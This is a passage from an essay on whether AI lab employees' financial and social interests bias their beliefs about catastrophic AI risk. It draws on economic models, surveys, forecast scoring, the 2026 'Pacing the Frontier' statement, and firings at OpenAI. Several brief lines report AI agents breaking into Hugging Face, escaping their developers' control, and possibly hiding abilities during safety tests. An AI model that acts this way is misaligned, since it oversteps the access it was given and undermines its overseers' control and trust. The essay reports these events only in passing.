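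Workers can still underestimate a danger they know about. If loggers put their risk at 6% when it is 10%, and coat-makers correctly put theirs at 1%, perceived risk rises with actual risk even though the loggers are too optimistic. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) reviews several studies that found this kind of error. Construction workers underestimated the risks of their routine tasks and overestimated those of tasks they rarely did. Railway shunters, who couple and uncouple train cars, also overestimated the risks of tasks that had a reputation for being dangerous. A survey of 915 workers on Norwegian oil platforms found that they associated danger more with disasters than with their everyday work.

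Familiarity could explain all of this without wishful thinking. A task stops feeling dangerous after someone has done it many times without an accident. If the oil workers had been suppressing their worst fears, they should have rarely thought about disasters.

The same thing could happen at a lab. An engineer who has helped release ten models without a catastrophe may feel relaxed about the eleventh, even if she owns no shares. Seabury and colleagues note that people also tend to judge risks one at a time rather than adding them up. If each release carried a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, 50 releases would carry a 22% chance, but people might not think any single release was worth stopping.

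### Why denial is cheap for one researcher

The worker at the chemical plant suffers from her own mistake, but an AI researcher who wrongly dismisses the risk of catastrophe mostly doesn't, because her actions make so little difference to whether a catastrophe happens. In *Mindful Economics*, a review of research on motivated beliefs, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) say that people's wishes are more likely to distort a belief when being wrong does them little harm. The usual example is politics, since a voter with mistaken opinions almost never changes the result of an election.

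Suppose instead that the device still costs 5 but removes only a millionth of the risk, because thousands of other people's decisions matter too. The worker won't buy it whatever she believes. Facing the facts leaves her with 8 in fear plus the expected loss of 10, or 18 in all, while denial leaves her with only the expected loss of 10. If the possible loss doubles, the totals are 28 and 20. Denial leaves her better off by 8 however bad the catastrophe is.

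This calculation counts only harm to the researcher herself. In the earlier example, a researcher's job at a lab saved about 32,000 lives on average. If she cares about those lives, ignoring the risk could be the worst mistake she ever makes. The calculation also doesn't apply to the head of a lab, whose decisions may change the risk much more than hers.

Denying the risk may also hurt someone socially. Bénabou and Tirole point out that political opinions can matter to a voter even if her vote has no effect, because they affect how she sees herself and how others see her. At a lab where everyone takes extinction seriously, an engineer who laughed at the idea might lose her colleagues' respect. She would then have a motive to worry more about the risk, or at least to appear more worried.

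### How denial can spread through an organisation

In *Groupthink* (2013), the Princeton economist Roland Bénabou extends the idea from one person to a group. Everyone in the group works on the same project and receives the same news about its prospects. If the news is bad, each person can accept it, ignore it, explain it away or forget it. Each then decides whether to continue. While they wait for the outcome, they feel hope or dread, depending on what they believe.

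The temptation to ignore bad news depends on what colleagues do about it. Volunteers raising money for a hospital might learn that donations will be much lower than they had hoped. If the others ignore the news and carry on, they will still raise something, which makes the news easier to accept. At an AI lab, a test might suggest that the next model may be uncontrollable. If the others ignore the result and carry on, the outcome will be worse than if they had stopped. Anyone who accepts the result must then also accept that her colleagues are heading for disaster, which gives her more reason to ignore it. Bénabou uses the term "Mutually Assured Delusion" for this tendency of denial to spread when it is harmful but limit itself when it is useful.

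This differs from ordinary herding, in which people copy others because the others may know something they don't. In Bénabou's model, everyone has seen the same evidence.

The same group can settle into either realism or denial if

(1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*) < (1 − *a*)(−*L*),

where *q* is the probability of good news, *H* is the project's value after good news, *L* is its value after bad news (a negative number), and *a* is the share of each person's result that depends on her own actions. Suppose good news has a probability of 80%, and the project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad. The left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 10(1 − *a*), so the condition holds if colleagues' actions account for more than 40% of each person's result. Now make bad news rarer but much worse, with a probability of 5% and a value of −30. The condition then holds if colleagues account for more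 than about 7%. (People must also care about hope and dread to a moderate degree. If they care very little they will all face the facts, and if they care a great deal they will all look away.)

Groups are most prone to shared delusion when their project will probably go well but has a small chance of disaster. Bénabou expects this especially with new and complex technologies, and in groups whose members can't easily escape the consequences of one another's mistakes. AI researchers can change jobs more easily than most people, but resigning from a lab would not protect them from an AI that killed everyone.

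Leaders have a particularly strong influence in the model because their decisions affect their staff more than their staff's decisions affect them. Staff can more easily take a warning seriously if the head of their lab does, and they have more reason to ignore it if she ignores it.

Bénabou's evidence comes largely from disasters such as the loss of two space shuttles and the collapse of Enron. He acknowledges that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market. Investigators rarely write reports about companies whose reckless optimism turned out well, so these cases can't show how often shared optimism leads to disaster. He also cites a study of the American housing bubble by Cheng and colleagues. It found that middle managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who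 covered other industries, and were slower to sell as prices fell. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed what their industry told its customers. But people who already had great faith in house prices may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business.

Several senior researchers at frontier labs have publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, so denial doesn't describe these labs very well. But a researcher can put the risk at 20% and still feel comfortable with her job if she convinces herself that her lab is more careful than the others, or that somebody else would do the same work if she left. Motivated reasoning might therefore affect researchers' views of their own role more than their estimates of the risk, and a survey that covered only those estimates would miss this effect.

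### Researchers in companies and universities

If working for a company makes people play down the risks of AI, company researchers should seem less worried than academics. They did in one respect in the London survey, where O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about these risks.

But when the team asked researchers for their biggest worry, about the same share in companies and universities named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK. The two results are compatible because a researcher's answer about the public depends on what she thinks other people believe, as well as on her own beliefs. She may think, for example, that the public worries too much about chatbots becoming conscious and too little about engineered viruses.

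The similar shares are also weaker evidence than they seem, because so few people named existential risk. Only 23% of respondents worked in companies or the public sector. Even if all of them worked in companies, the survey would probably have missed a difference of one percentage point, such as 2.5% in companies and 3.5% in universities, which would be large in relative terms.

Some of the other answers are more informative because the companies' interests are clearer. AI companies benefit from training their models on any text or images they find online. Yet 43% of researchers in industry said that companies should need the creator's explicit permission to do this, compared with 47% of academics, and the difference was not statistically significant. Industry researchers were also more likely than academics to name hype as their main worry (7%, compared with 4%), although hype helps their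 employers raise money, and slightly more likely to name job losses (9%, compared with 7%).

2% of researchers in universities and research organisations named environmental damage, while almost nobody in a company did. This difference fits the companies' interests, since training large models uses a lot of electricity. It could also arise because people who care most about the climate avoid working for AI companies.

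These results are hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to adopt whatever beliefs suit an employer, but a weaker tendency could easily exist. The survey covered companies of all kinds, and most of their staff presumably had less money at stake than an early employee of Anthropic or OpenAI. It also recorded only what people were willing to write down, so someone afraid to criticise her employer would look the same as someone with no worries.

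### Are the people closest to a technology the least certain?

O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers who work directly on AI to be less certain about it than people one step removed. The idea comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the engineers behind the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The people who produced the test results knew how many assumptions had gone into them. Managers and officers who relied on the results without producing them were more confident. Outsiders who distrusted the programme were also doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough", because uncertainty is lowest among people at a middle distance from the work.

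At an AI lab, the researchers who test a model might know how easily a different test could have given a different result. A sales manager might see only a summary with the passing result. If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, the sales manager will be more certain than the researchers that the model is safe, and a critic who has never worked at a lab will have the most doubts about the test. So two people at the same company could view the same evidence very differently, and comparing companies with universities would hide this.

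The London team concludes that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain, but its survey does not show this. The team found a wide range of opinions, and people can disagree without being unsure. If half of a lab is certain that AI will be safe and the other half is certain that it won't, opinions vary as much as they can and nobody is uncertain. On the question about training data, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. That is the opposite of what the team expected, although the question is about what companies should be allowed to do, not how the technology works.

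A better test would be to ask people in different jobs for the range they consider reasonable as well as a best guess. Two employees might both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, but one might give a range of 1% to 40% and the other 8% to 12%. If the people who train and test the models gave the widest ranges, MacKenzie's claim would have some support.

Motivated reasoning depends on the evidence leaving some doubt. An engineer can't easily persuade herself that a bridge is safe after it has collapsed. But if the evidence is consistent with a risk from AI anywhere between 1% and 40%, a researcher could pick 2% because it suits her, without contradicting anything she knows.

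### How Bengio explains his change of mind

In May 2023, the BBC ran a headline saying that Yoshua Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He replied that August in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, explaining that he had never said this but had been trying to describe a psychological challenge. He hoped that describing his own soul-searching might help explain why leading AI researchers who are generally rational and share the same humanist values disagree so strongly about existential risk.

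Bengio writes that for most of his career he did not think about how people might use his research for harm. AI was so far from human abilities that the work seemed like "a pure pursuit of knowledge". Then he began to doubt his earlier estimates of how far off human-level AI was. He now thinks that he was "wrong and short-sighted", and that he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of AI systems more capable than people.

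Evidence alone can explain part of Bengio's change of mind. If AI is weak and improving slowly, it is reasonable to spend little time on what would happen if it surpassed us, and to think again when it improves. But Bengio evidently believes that psychology also played a part, since he describes the change as a psychological struggle as well as a response to evidence. To accept that AI might be catastrophic, he had to question the value of work to which he had given decades. On Akerlof and Dickens's account, facing the facts would have been painful for him, and ignoring them appeared harmless while human-level AI seemed remote.

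Bengio may not remember his earlier motives accurately. People who change their minds in either direction often describe their old view as a kind of blindness. A researcher who had stopped worrying about AI, for example, might say that she had been caught up in her friends' panic. Still, Bengio changed his view while he was a professor in Montreal, two years before he founded his safety nonprofit, LawZero, so his new job can't have caused the change, though it might now make it harder for him to return to his old view.

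### The same accusation against people who warn

Safety researchers have interests too. A nonprofit that studies how AI might kill everyone will find it hard to raise money and pay its staff if its donors stop believing that this could happen. Someone who has spent ten years trying to prevent a catastrophe may also have made most of her friends through the work, and may think of it as the most important thing she has done. If she came to believe that the risk was one in 10,000, she would have to wonder whether she had wasted those years.

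Believing that AI is dangerous gives a safety researcher's work meaning, but it is also frightening. The most comfortable belief for her may be that the danger is great and that her own research is reducing it. If so, motivated reasoning would make safety researchers overestimate both the risk and how much good they do.

Companies can also gain from talk of danger. If a chief executive says his product might overthrow humanity, investors may conclude that it is very powerful, and employees with shares would profit. But such warnings could also lead politicians to regulate the company or persuade worried staff to leave, so it is unclear whether they help the company overall. A warning made for publicity also differs from motivated reasoning, because the person who gives it need not believe it.

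O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while having a political or financial stake in it. This is sensible, but it applies to almost everyone who knows much about frontier AI. Lab staff have shares, safety researchers have donors, academics may want grants or resent the companies for hiring their best students, and critics of AI hype may have books to sell.

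We can use an accusation of bias to judge how much weight to give someone's testimony, but not whether AI is dangerous. Suppose 90 out of 100 lab employees would say AI is safe if it were, and 70 would still say so if it were dangerous, because the belief suits them. The rest would say it is dangerous. Hearing one employee say AI is safe should then lower our odds of danger by only about a fifth, while hearing one say it is dangerous should triple them, because 30 employees would say that if it were true and only 10 if it were false.

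If 90 out of 100 safety researchers would warn of danger if it existed, and 70 would warn even if it didn't, their warnings are weak evidence of danger. We would learn a lot more if one of them announced that the problem was much smaller than she had thought. People on either side of the debate are more informative when they say things that hurt their own interests, but it can be hard to know what those interests are. If talk of danger helps to sell AI, for example, an AI company employee's warning deserves less weight than it seems to.

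Someone who discounts the opinions of everyone with a stake can rely only on the arguments themselves and any evidence about whose judgment has been good.

### Scoring the forecasts

The accuracy of people's past predictions is one kind of evidence. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with events in October 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

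| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was above most forecasters) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, again well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
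| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, whose respondents were hardly outsiders but were wrong by almost three decades.

Company leaders had a clear financial interest in predicting rapid progress, but their forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters, who had much less at stake. These results weaken the case for dismissing the leaders' forecasts as marketing. That interest may still have biased them, since they predicted faster progress than occurred, but inside knowledge can make a biased forecaster more accurate than an unbiased one who lacks it.

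The scores are also less conclusive than the number of questions suggests, because the 18 months were closer to one test than to a dozen. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. It did, so nearly everyone who had expected this did well on nearly every question about capabilities. If progress had slowed, the same company leaders might have looked like the worst forecasters.

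Forecasters did better in other reviews. Epoch AI, a research group, checked a set of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median was mostly close. It was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, compared with an actual 40.7%), too low on a test of simple computer use (60%, compared with 72.6%), and about 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. So whether almost everyone underestimated AI depends partly on whose forecasts are counted and when those forecasts were made. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet.

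Todd has a stake in this, because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and his scoring supports that argument. But he also reports the forecasts he got badly wrong, including his 7% chance that AI would make its breakthrough in mathematics by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent, have also published results that count against them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable questions was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

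Todd scored no questions about catastrophe. Someone could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about whether a superhuman AI would obey its owners. The leaders' record is a reason to take their timelines seriously, but it doesn't support their views on safety, whether reassuring or alarming.

Forecasts of extinction are almost impossible to score, because a catastrophe may leave nobody to check them and a year without one provides very little evidence. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 1%, and both spread the risk evenly over 75 years. A year without a catastrophe would favour the second researcher's forecast by a factor of only 1.001.

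Accuracy on other questions doesn't settle whose estimate of AI risk is right either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. The experts had given much higher probabilities of AI causing extinction than the superforecasters, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

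Scoring forecasts of smaller events that bear on the danger would be more useful. Researchers could estimate the chance that, within a year, a lab's AI will escape the system meant to contain it, or hide its abilities during a safety test. People who expect trouble would presumably give higher probabilities than those who think AI is easy to control. After enough forecasts, one side would look better calibrated. A good record on small failures of control would still be imperfect evidence about extinction, but much better than a good record on maths tests.

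### Watching beliefs change when interests change

Forecast scores show who was right, but not why people believed what they did. To detect motivated reasoning, researchers have to change someone's interests and see whether her beliefs change to match.

Bénabou and Tirole describe a 1995 experiment in which Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit over a traffic accident and assigned one person to each side. Everyone could earn money by correctly predicting what the judge had decided. People who learned their role before reading the file made very different predictions, each favouring their own side. Those who learned it afterwards disagreed much less. Since the roles were assigned at random, the two sides can't have differed from the start, and the money gave people a reason to predict honestly.

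Someone could easily run a version of this experiment with AI researchers. Each would read the same test results for an unreleased model and predict whether independent reviewers would call it safe. Some would learn beforehand that they were on the launch team or the safety team, and others only afterwards. If the teams disagreed more when they knew their roles beforehand, even an imaginary job would have changed how researchers read the evidence. A real job lasts for years and can make people rich, so its effect might be much larger, though real employees also learn much more about the models.

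Outside laboratory experiments, the best opportunities to test whether people's interests affect their beliefs about risk come when those interests change for reasons unrelated to new evidence about AI. Suppose an AI company's share price halves because interest rates have risen. Before the fall, employees with many shares put the chance of catastrophe at 5% on average, and those with few put it at 10%. Afterwards, the averages are 8% and 11%. News that reached both groups could explain a rise of one percentage point in each. The other two points in the first group would suggest that owning the shares had been lowering its estimates.

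The comparison would be much less useful if the price fell because a model had done something alarming, since large shareholders may be senior staff who know more about what happened. The dates when employees receive their shares and can sell them are better in this respect, because companies usually set them long in advance. A researcher could ask employees for estimates a month before they are free to sell, and again a month after they have sold. Employees who sell everything may already have been losing faith in the company, so the fairest comparison would be between everyone who became free to sell that month and similar colleagues who had to wait another year.

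The same approach works for safety researchers, whose interests change when a grant ends or a company offers them a job. But people often start to change their minds before they resign, so the study would need several surveys before the move, beginning well before anyone had started looking for a new job.

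## Whether worried staff can change what their company does

A researcher can be right about the danger and honest with herself about her part in it without changing what her employer does. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay by Vojta Kovarik on the forum LessWrong, describes how a company could gamble with human survival even if nearly all its staff would rather it didn't.

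Kovarik imagines an AI company choosing between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. Suppose the company is worth 100 and its value falls in proportion to its market share. Destroying the world would cost the company 100, the same as bankruptcy, so taking the risk leaves it worth 90 on average, while losing the market share leaves it worth 80. A company run purely for money would take the risk, but its staff would presumably rather lose the market share.

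Worried staff may fail to change what their company does for several reasons. The company may have hired people who underestimate the risk, or people too shy to object. It may have split the relevant facts among teams that rarely talk. Or the staff may be unable to act together. Suppose a launch needs 50 engineers, all of whom would rather delay it. If one refuses to work on it, the company replaces her and launches a week late. If 30 refuse at once, the launch might slip by a year. Each engineer might refuse if she knew that 29 others would, but asking around is risky when dissenters lose their jobs, so all 50 may keep working on the launch.

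Companies can develop these habits without anyone planning them. Kovarik thinks they mostly pick them up by competing with one another. He offers the habits as examples of what could happen, not as a description of the real labs, and he allows that a lab's internal workings might make it more responsible overall.

One of his mechanisms, the duty to serve shareholders, is weaker at frontier labs than at most companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's name as "Anthropic, PBC", where PBC stands for public benefit corporation. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its public purpose against shareholders' profits, so they could defend a costly delay in court, but the law doesn't require them to delay.

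### A reply from inside OpenAI

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, answered Kovarik in the comments. He agreed that selective hiring was "very real". Many people who fear extinction refuse to join OpenAI, he said, and many who care a lot become stressed and leave. He doubted that the company hid much by dividing up information, because in his experience teams at a large company don't talk to one another unless someone works hard to make them.

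Gao also rejected the premise. He guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff did not take existential risk from AGI seriously, and that most probably did not take AGI itself seriously. He compared them with Amazon employees, few of whom have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. If he was right, OpenAI acted as though its staff were unworried because most of them were, and there was little gap between belief and action to explain.

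His account of how projects get support is more discouraging for the worried minority than the threat of dismissal is. He wrote that alignment work at OpenAI gets a huge boost if it makes models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. A researcher who joined to work on controlling superintelligence might spend her year making the current chatbot follow instructions. She would still be worried, and the company would count her as safety staff, but she would not be doing the work she thought most important.

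Another commenter suggested that many employees want their company to take risks *because* they are worried. They think a less responsible rival would take its place if it went bankrupt. This reasoning can be sensible, but the commenter found it worrying that so many people at so many labs believe it. If the staff of four competing labs each think their own is the most responsible, at least three of the groups are wrong.

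### Shares and votes

Slowing down could also cost employees a lot of money. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 staff that year and spent £258 million on them. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* reports that £87 million of this was salaries and £168 million was shares, or about £1.5 million in shares per person. If a decision to slow down cut the share price by a fifth, the average employee would lose about £300,000 on that one year's shares.

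The same is true of Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that the company's spending on stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while its spending on cash pay rose by $510 million.

Shares also give staff a reason to prevent accidents that would frighten customers, such as a model deleting their files. They add almost nothing to the reasons for preventing extinction, because nobody would be left to buy the shares. Money may matter less to the most influential employees. Gao thought that quite a few senior people at OpenAI no longer worked for financial gain, and people with enough money to retire can more easily risk their jobs by objecting.

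Employees have few formal ways to overrule their leaders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a board with seven seats before the company's planned share sale. Common shareholders elected two directors, preferred shareholders elected one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body set up to protect the company's public mission, elected four. The structure filed in October 2026 gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share (*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI, 2026), so they can outvote all other shareholders combined, including employees.

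Staff votes would matter more if the founders disagreed with the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. Staff would then have real power, but only to help the founders prevail.

If the few people who control a company were less worried than the rest of its staff, that would explain the gap between what staff believe and what the company does. But the people who control Anthropic say they are no less worried. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several other co-founders signed the same public statement as hundreds of their employees.

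### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

That statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It argues that the world may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole.

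The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop such means. They do not ask anyone to use those means once they exist, specify a level of danger at which they should be used, or ask their own employers to slow down first. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later.

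A copy of the list made on the first day shows 1,134 signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of all signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The total number of signatures soon reached 1,171, and according to Willison (2026) it was 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, but also people who are not AI researchers, such as recruiters, salespeople and a network engineer.

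Most staff did not sign. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. At that rate of growth, it probably had 4,500 to 4,900 in late July, so its first-day signatories made up 11% or 12% of the company. OpenAI's share is harder to estimate. It had about 770 employees in November 2023, and Gao wrote that the company had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there. If that continued, it had almost 5,000 employees by July 2026, and about 7% of them signed on the first day. Tiny shares of Google and Meta staff signed, but most people at those companies don't work on frontier AI.

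These percentages don't show how many employees are worried. Some worried employees presumably didn't sign because they missed the statement, distrusted the government or thought the request too weak. And some signatories weren't very alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought that good outcomes were the most likely ones. Still, the percentages fit Gao's impression that deeply worried people are a minority at OpenAI better than they fit Kovarik's description of a company where virtually everyone would choose caution.

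### What the signatories wrote about racing

Seventy of the signatories added comments, and at least 13 of them mentioned a race. Gao called it "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that no individual actor was willing to stop alone. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, had the impression that all the labs were "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Hadfield had seen the pace put pressure on labs to cut corners on safety. (Coxon, who also signed while he was at Anthropic, later said that he had not seen the company do so.)

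Few commenters criticised their own employer. One exception was Swante Scholz of Google, who worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Most described the race as something that happened to their company, or to all companies at once.

They also disagreed about which race mattered. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that the larger threat was an arms race with China. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the US to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen, an engineer at Google, saw China's stated interest in cooperation as a reason to work with it. An agreement among American companies would satisfy some of the signatories and alarm others.

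John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helped create common knowledge. Jeff Klingner of Google similarly hoped that people at different labs and in different countries would see that the others also wanted to slow down. The 50 engineers in the earlier example lack this common knowledge. Before July, a worried engineer at OpenAI might have thought that only a dozen colleagues agreed with her. Afterwards she knew of hundreds, although she still didn't know how many would refuse to work on a launch.

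Schulman also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. His was one of the few comments to suggest what companies could do on their own. Grace Atwood of Anthropic also suggested that the industry move more of its effort into safety research rather than do less research.

### Whether it changed anything

*Pacing the Frontier* is a poor test of whether staff can move a reluctant employer, because the employers were mostly willing. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it from their official accounts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 4 June, almost eight weeks before its staff signed, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

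At Meta, by contrast, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published an article on the same day arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the more dangerous course, as Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the statement. So at least one senior employee felt able to disagree in public, though we can't tell how many others at Meta wanted to and didn't.

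On 12 September, four days after Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, voiced support. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei set out a three-part plan and committed Anthropic to carrying out the first part alone, by giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems.

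The US and Chinese governments would both have had to agree to the proposals, and neither did. President Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China, and Beijing called the proposals "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier: Why experts question the validity of an AI slowdown* (2026).

Six weeks later, Anthropic filed the documents for its share sale. Mowshowitz concludes from them that the company will admit the evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Employees who had hoped it would slow down got more outside scrutiny instead. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which the signatories wanted to be able to pace, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

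It is hard to say how much the staff contributed even to that. The sequence of events suggests that Coxon's resignation and the enormous attention it received may have led Amodei to write his essay sooner. But he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* himself in July, and AI agents had been escaping their developers' control all summer. He might have been worried enough to write the same essay even if nobody had resigned.

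### Two times when staff got their way

There are clearer cases of employees changing a technology company's course. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but the programme continued, and Palantir, a defence software company, took over much of the work.

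If worried staff persuaded a frontier lab to stop training more powerful models for six months while its rivals continued, the lab would lose customers and perhaps its best researchers. A less careful company might still release a more dangerous model almost as soon. This is the main reason to ask a government to act, since a rule for every lab wouldn't leave the careful ones behind. But it doesn't fully excuse a lab that waits for such a rule, because a leading lab that slows down gives the others one less competitor to fear.

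In the second case, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days, and three board members who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024).

So a lab's employees can overturn even the firing of its chief executive in less than a week. In this case nearly all of them agreed, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and many stood to make money from a planned share sale that Altman's dismissal had put in doubt. Staff who wanted to stop a dangerous launch could also threaten to leave, but their shares would give them a reason not to, and 7% or 12% of a company would have much less leverage than 90%.

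### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Employees who want to warn colleagues or the public have to consider what they might lose. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

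When journalists revealed the terms, Altman apologised. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. But the threat could work without being carried out, since a departing employee couldn't be sure that OpenAI wouldn't take back her shares.

Kokotajlo also told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on people inside OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained more influence over what was fit to publish. This would affect outsiders' view of the risk as well as the researchers' careers.

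In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI. They asked companies

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks,
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body,
- to support a culture of open criticism, and
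- not to punish people who make risk-related confidential information public after other channels have failed.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously, whereas most signatories of the 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, gave their names. One reason may be that the 2024 signatories asked employers to give something up, while the 2026 signatories asked the government to do something that their employers also wanted. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 people to sign the 2026 statement, or 24%, withheld their names, although their companies supported it. Some may have been more afraid of strangers online than of their managers.

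### The dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had worked on safety. He said the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had angered managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

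Gao replied to Kovarik that this was the only case he knew of in which OpenAI could be accused of firing someone for acting on beliefs about existential risk, and that the circumstances were complicated. He said most of the worried people who left had felt sidelined and chosen to go. He wrote this before October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

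ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter from the three, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

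Both accounts may be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about information while doing what they thought safety required, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule more strictly because it disliked what they were doing. Knowing how OpenAI treats similar breaches elsewhere would help. Its account is more plausible if it has also dismissed product staff for sharing comparable material with a supplier, while the researchers' account is more plausible if those staff usually get a warning.

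Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier* and commented that she worried about a race in automated AI research unless companies' incentives changed. That is unlikely to be why she lost the job, since OpenAI had also endorsed the statement.

The three also wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. This could be true even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. A safety researcher who has to talk to outside evaluators but doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong may tell them less. The evaluators would then learn less about the company's models, even though nobody had ordered staff to keep quiet.

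### How many people keep quiet

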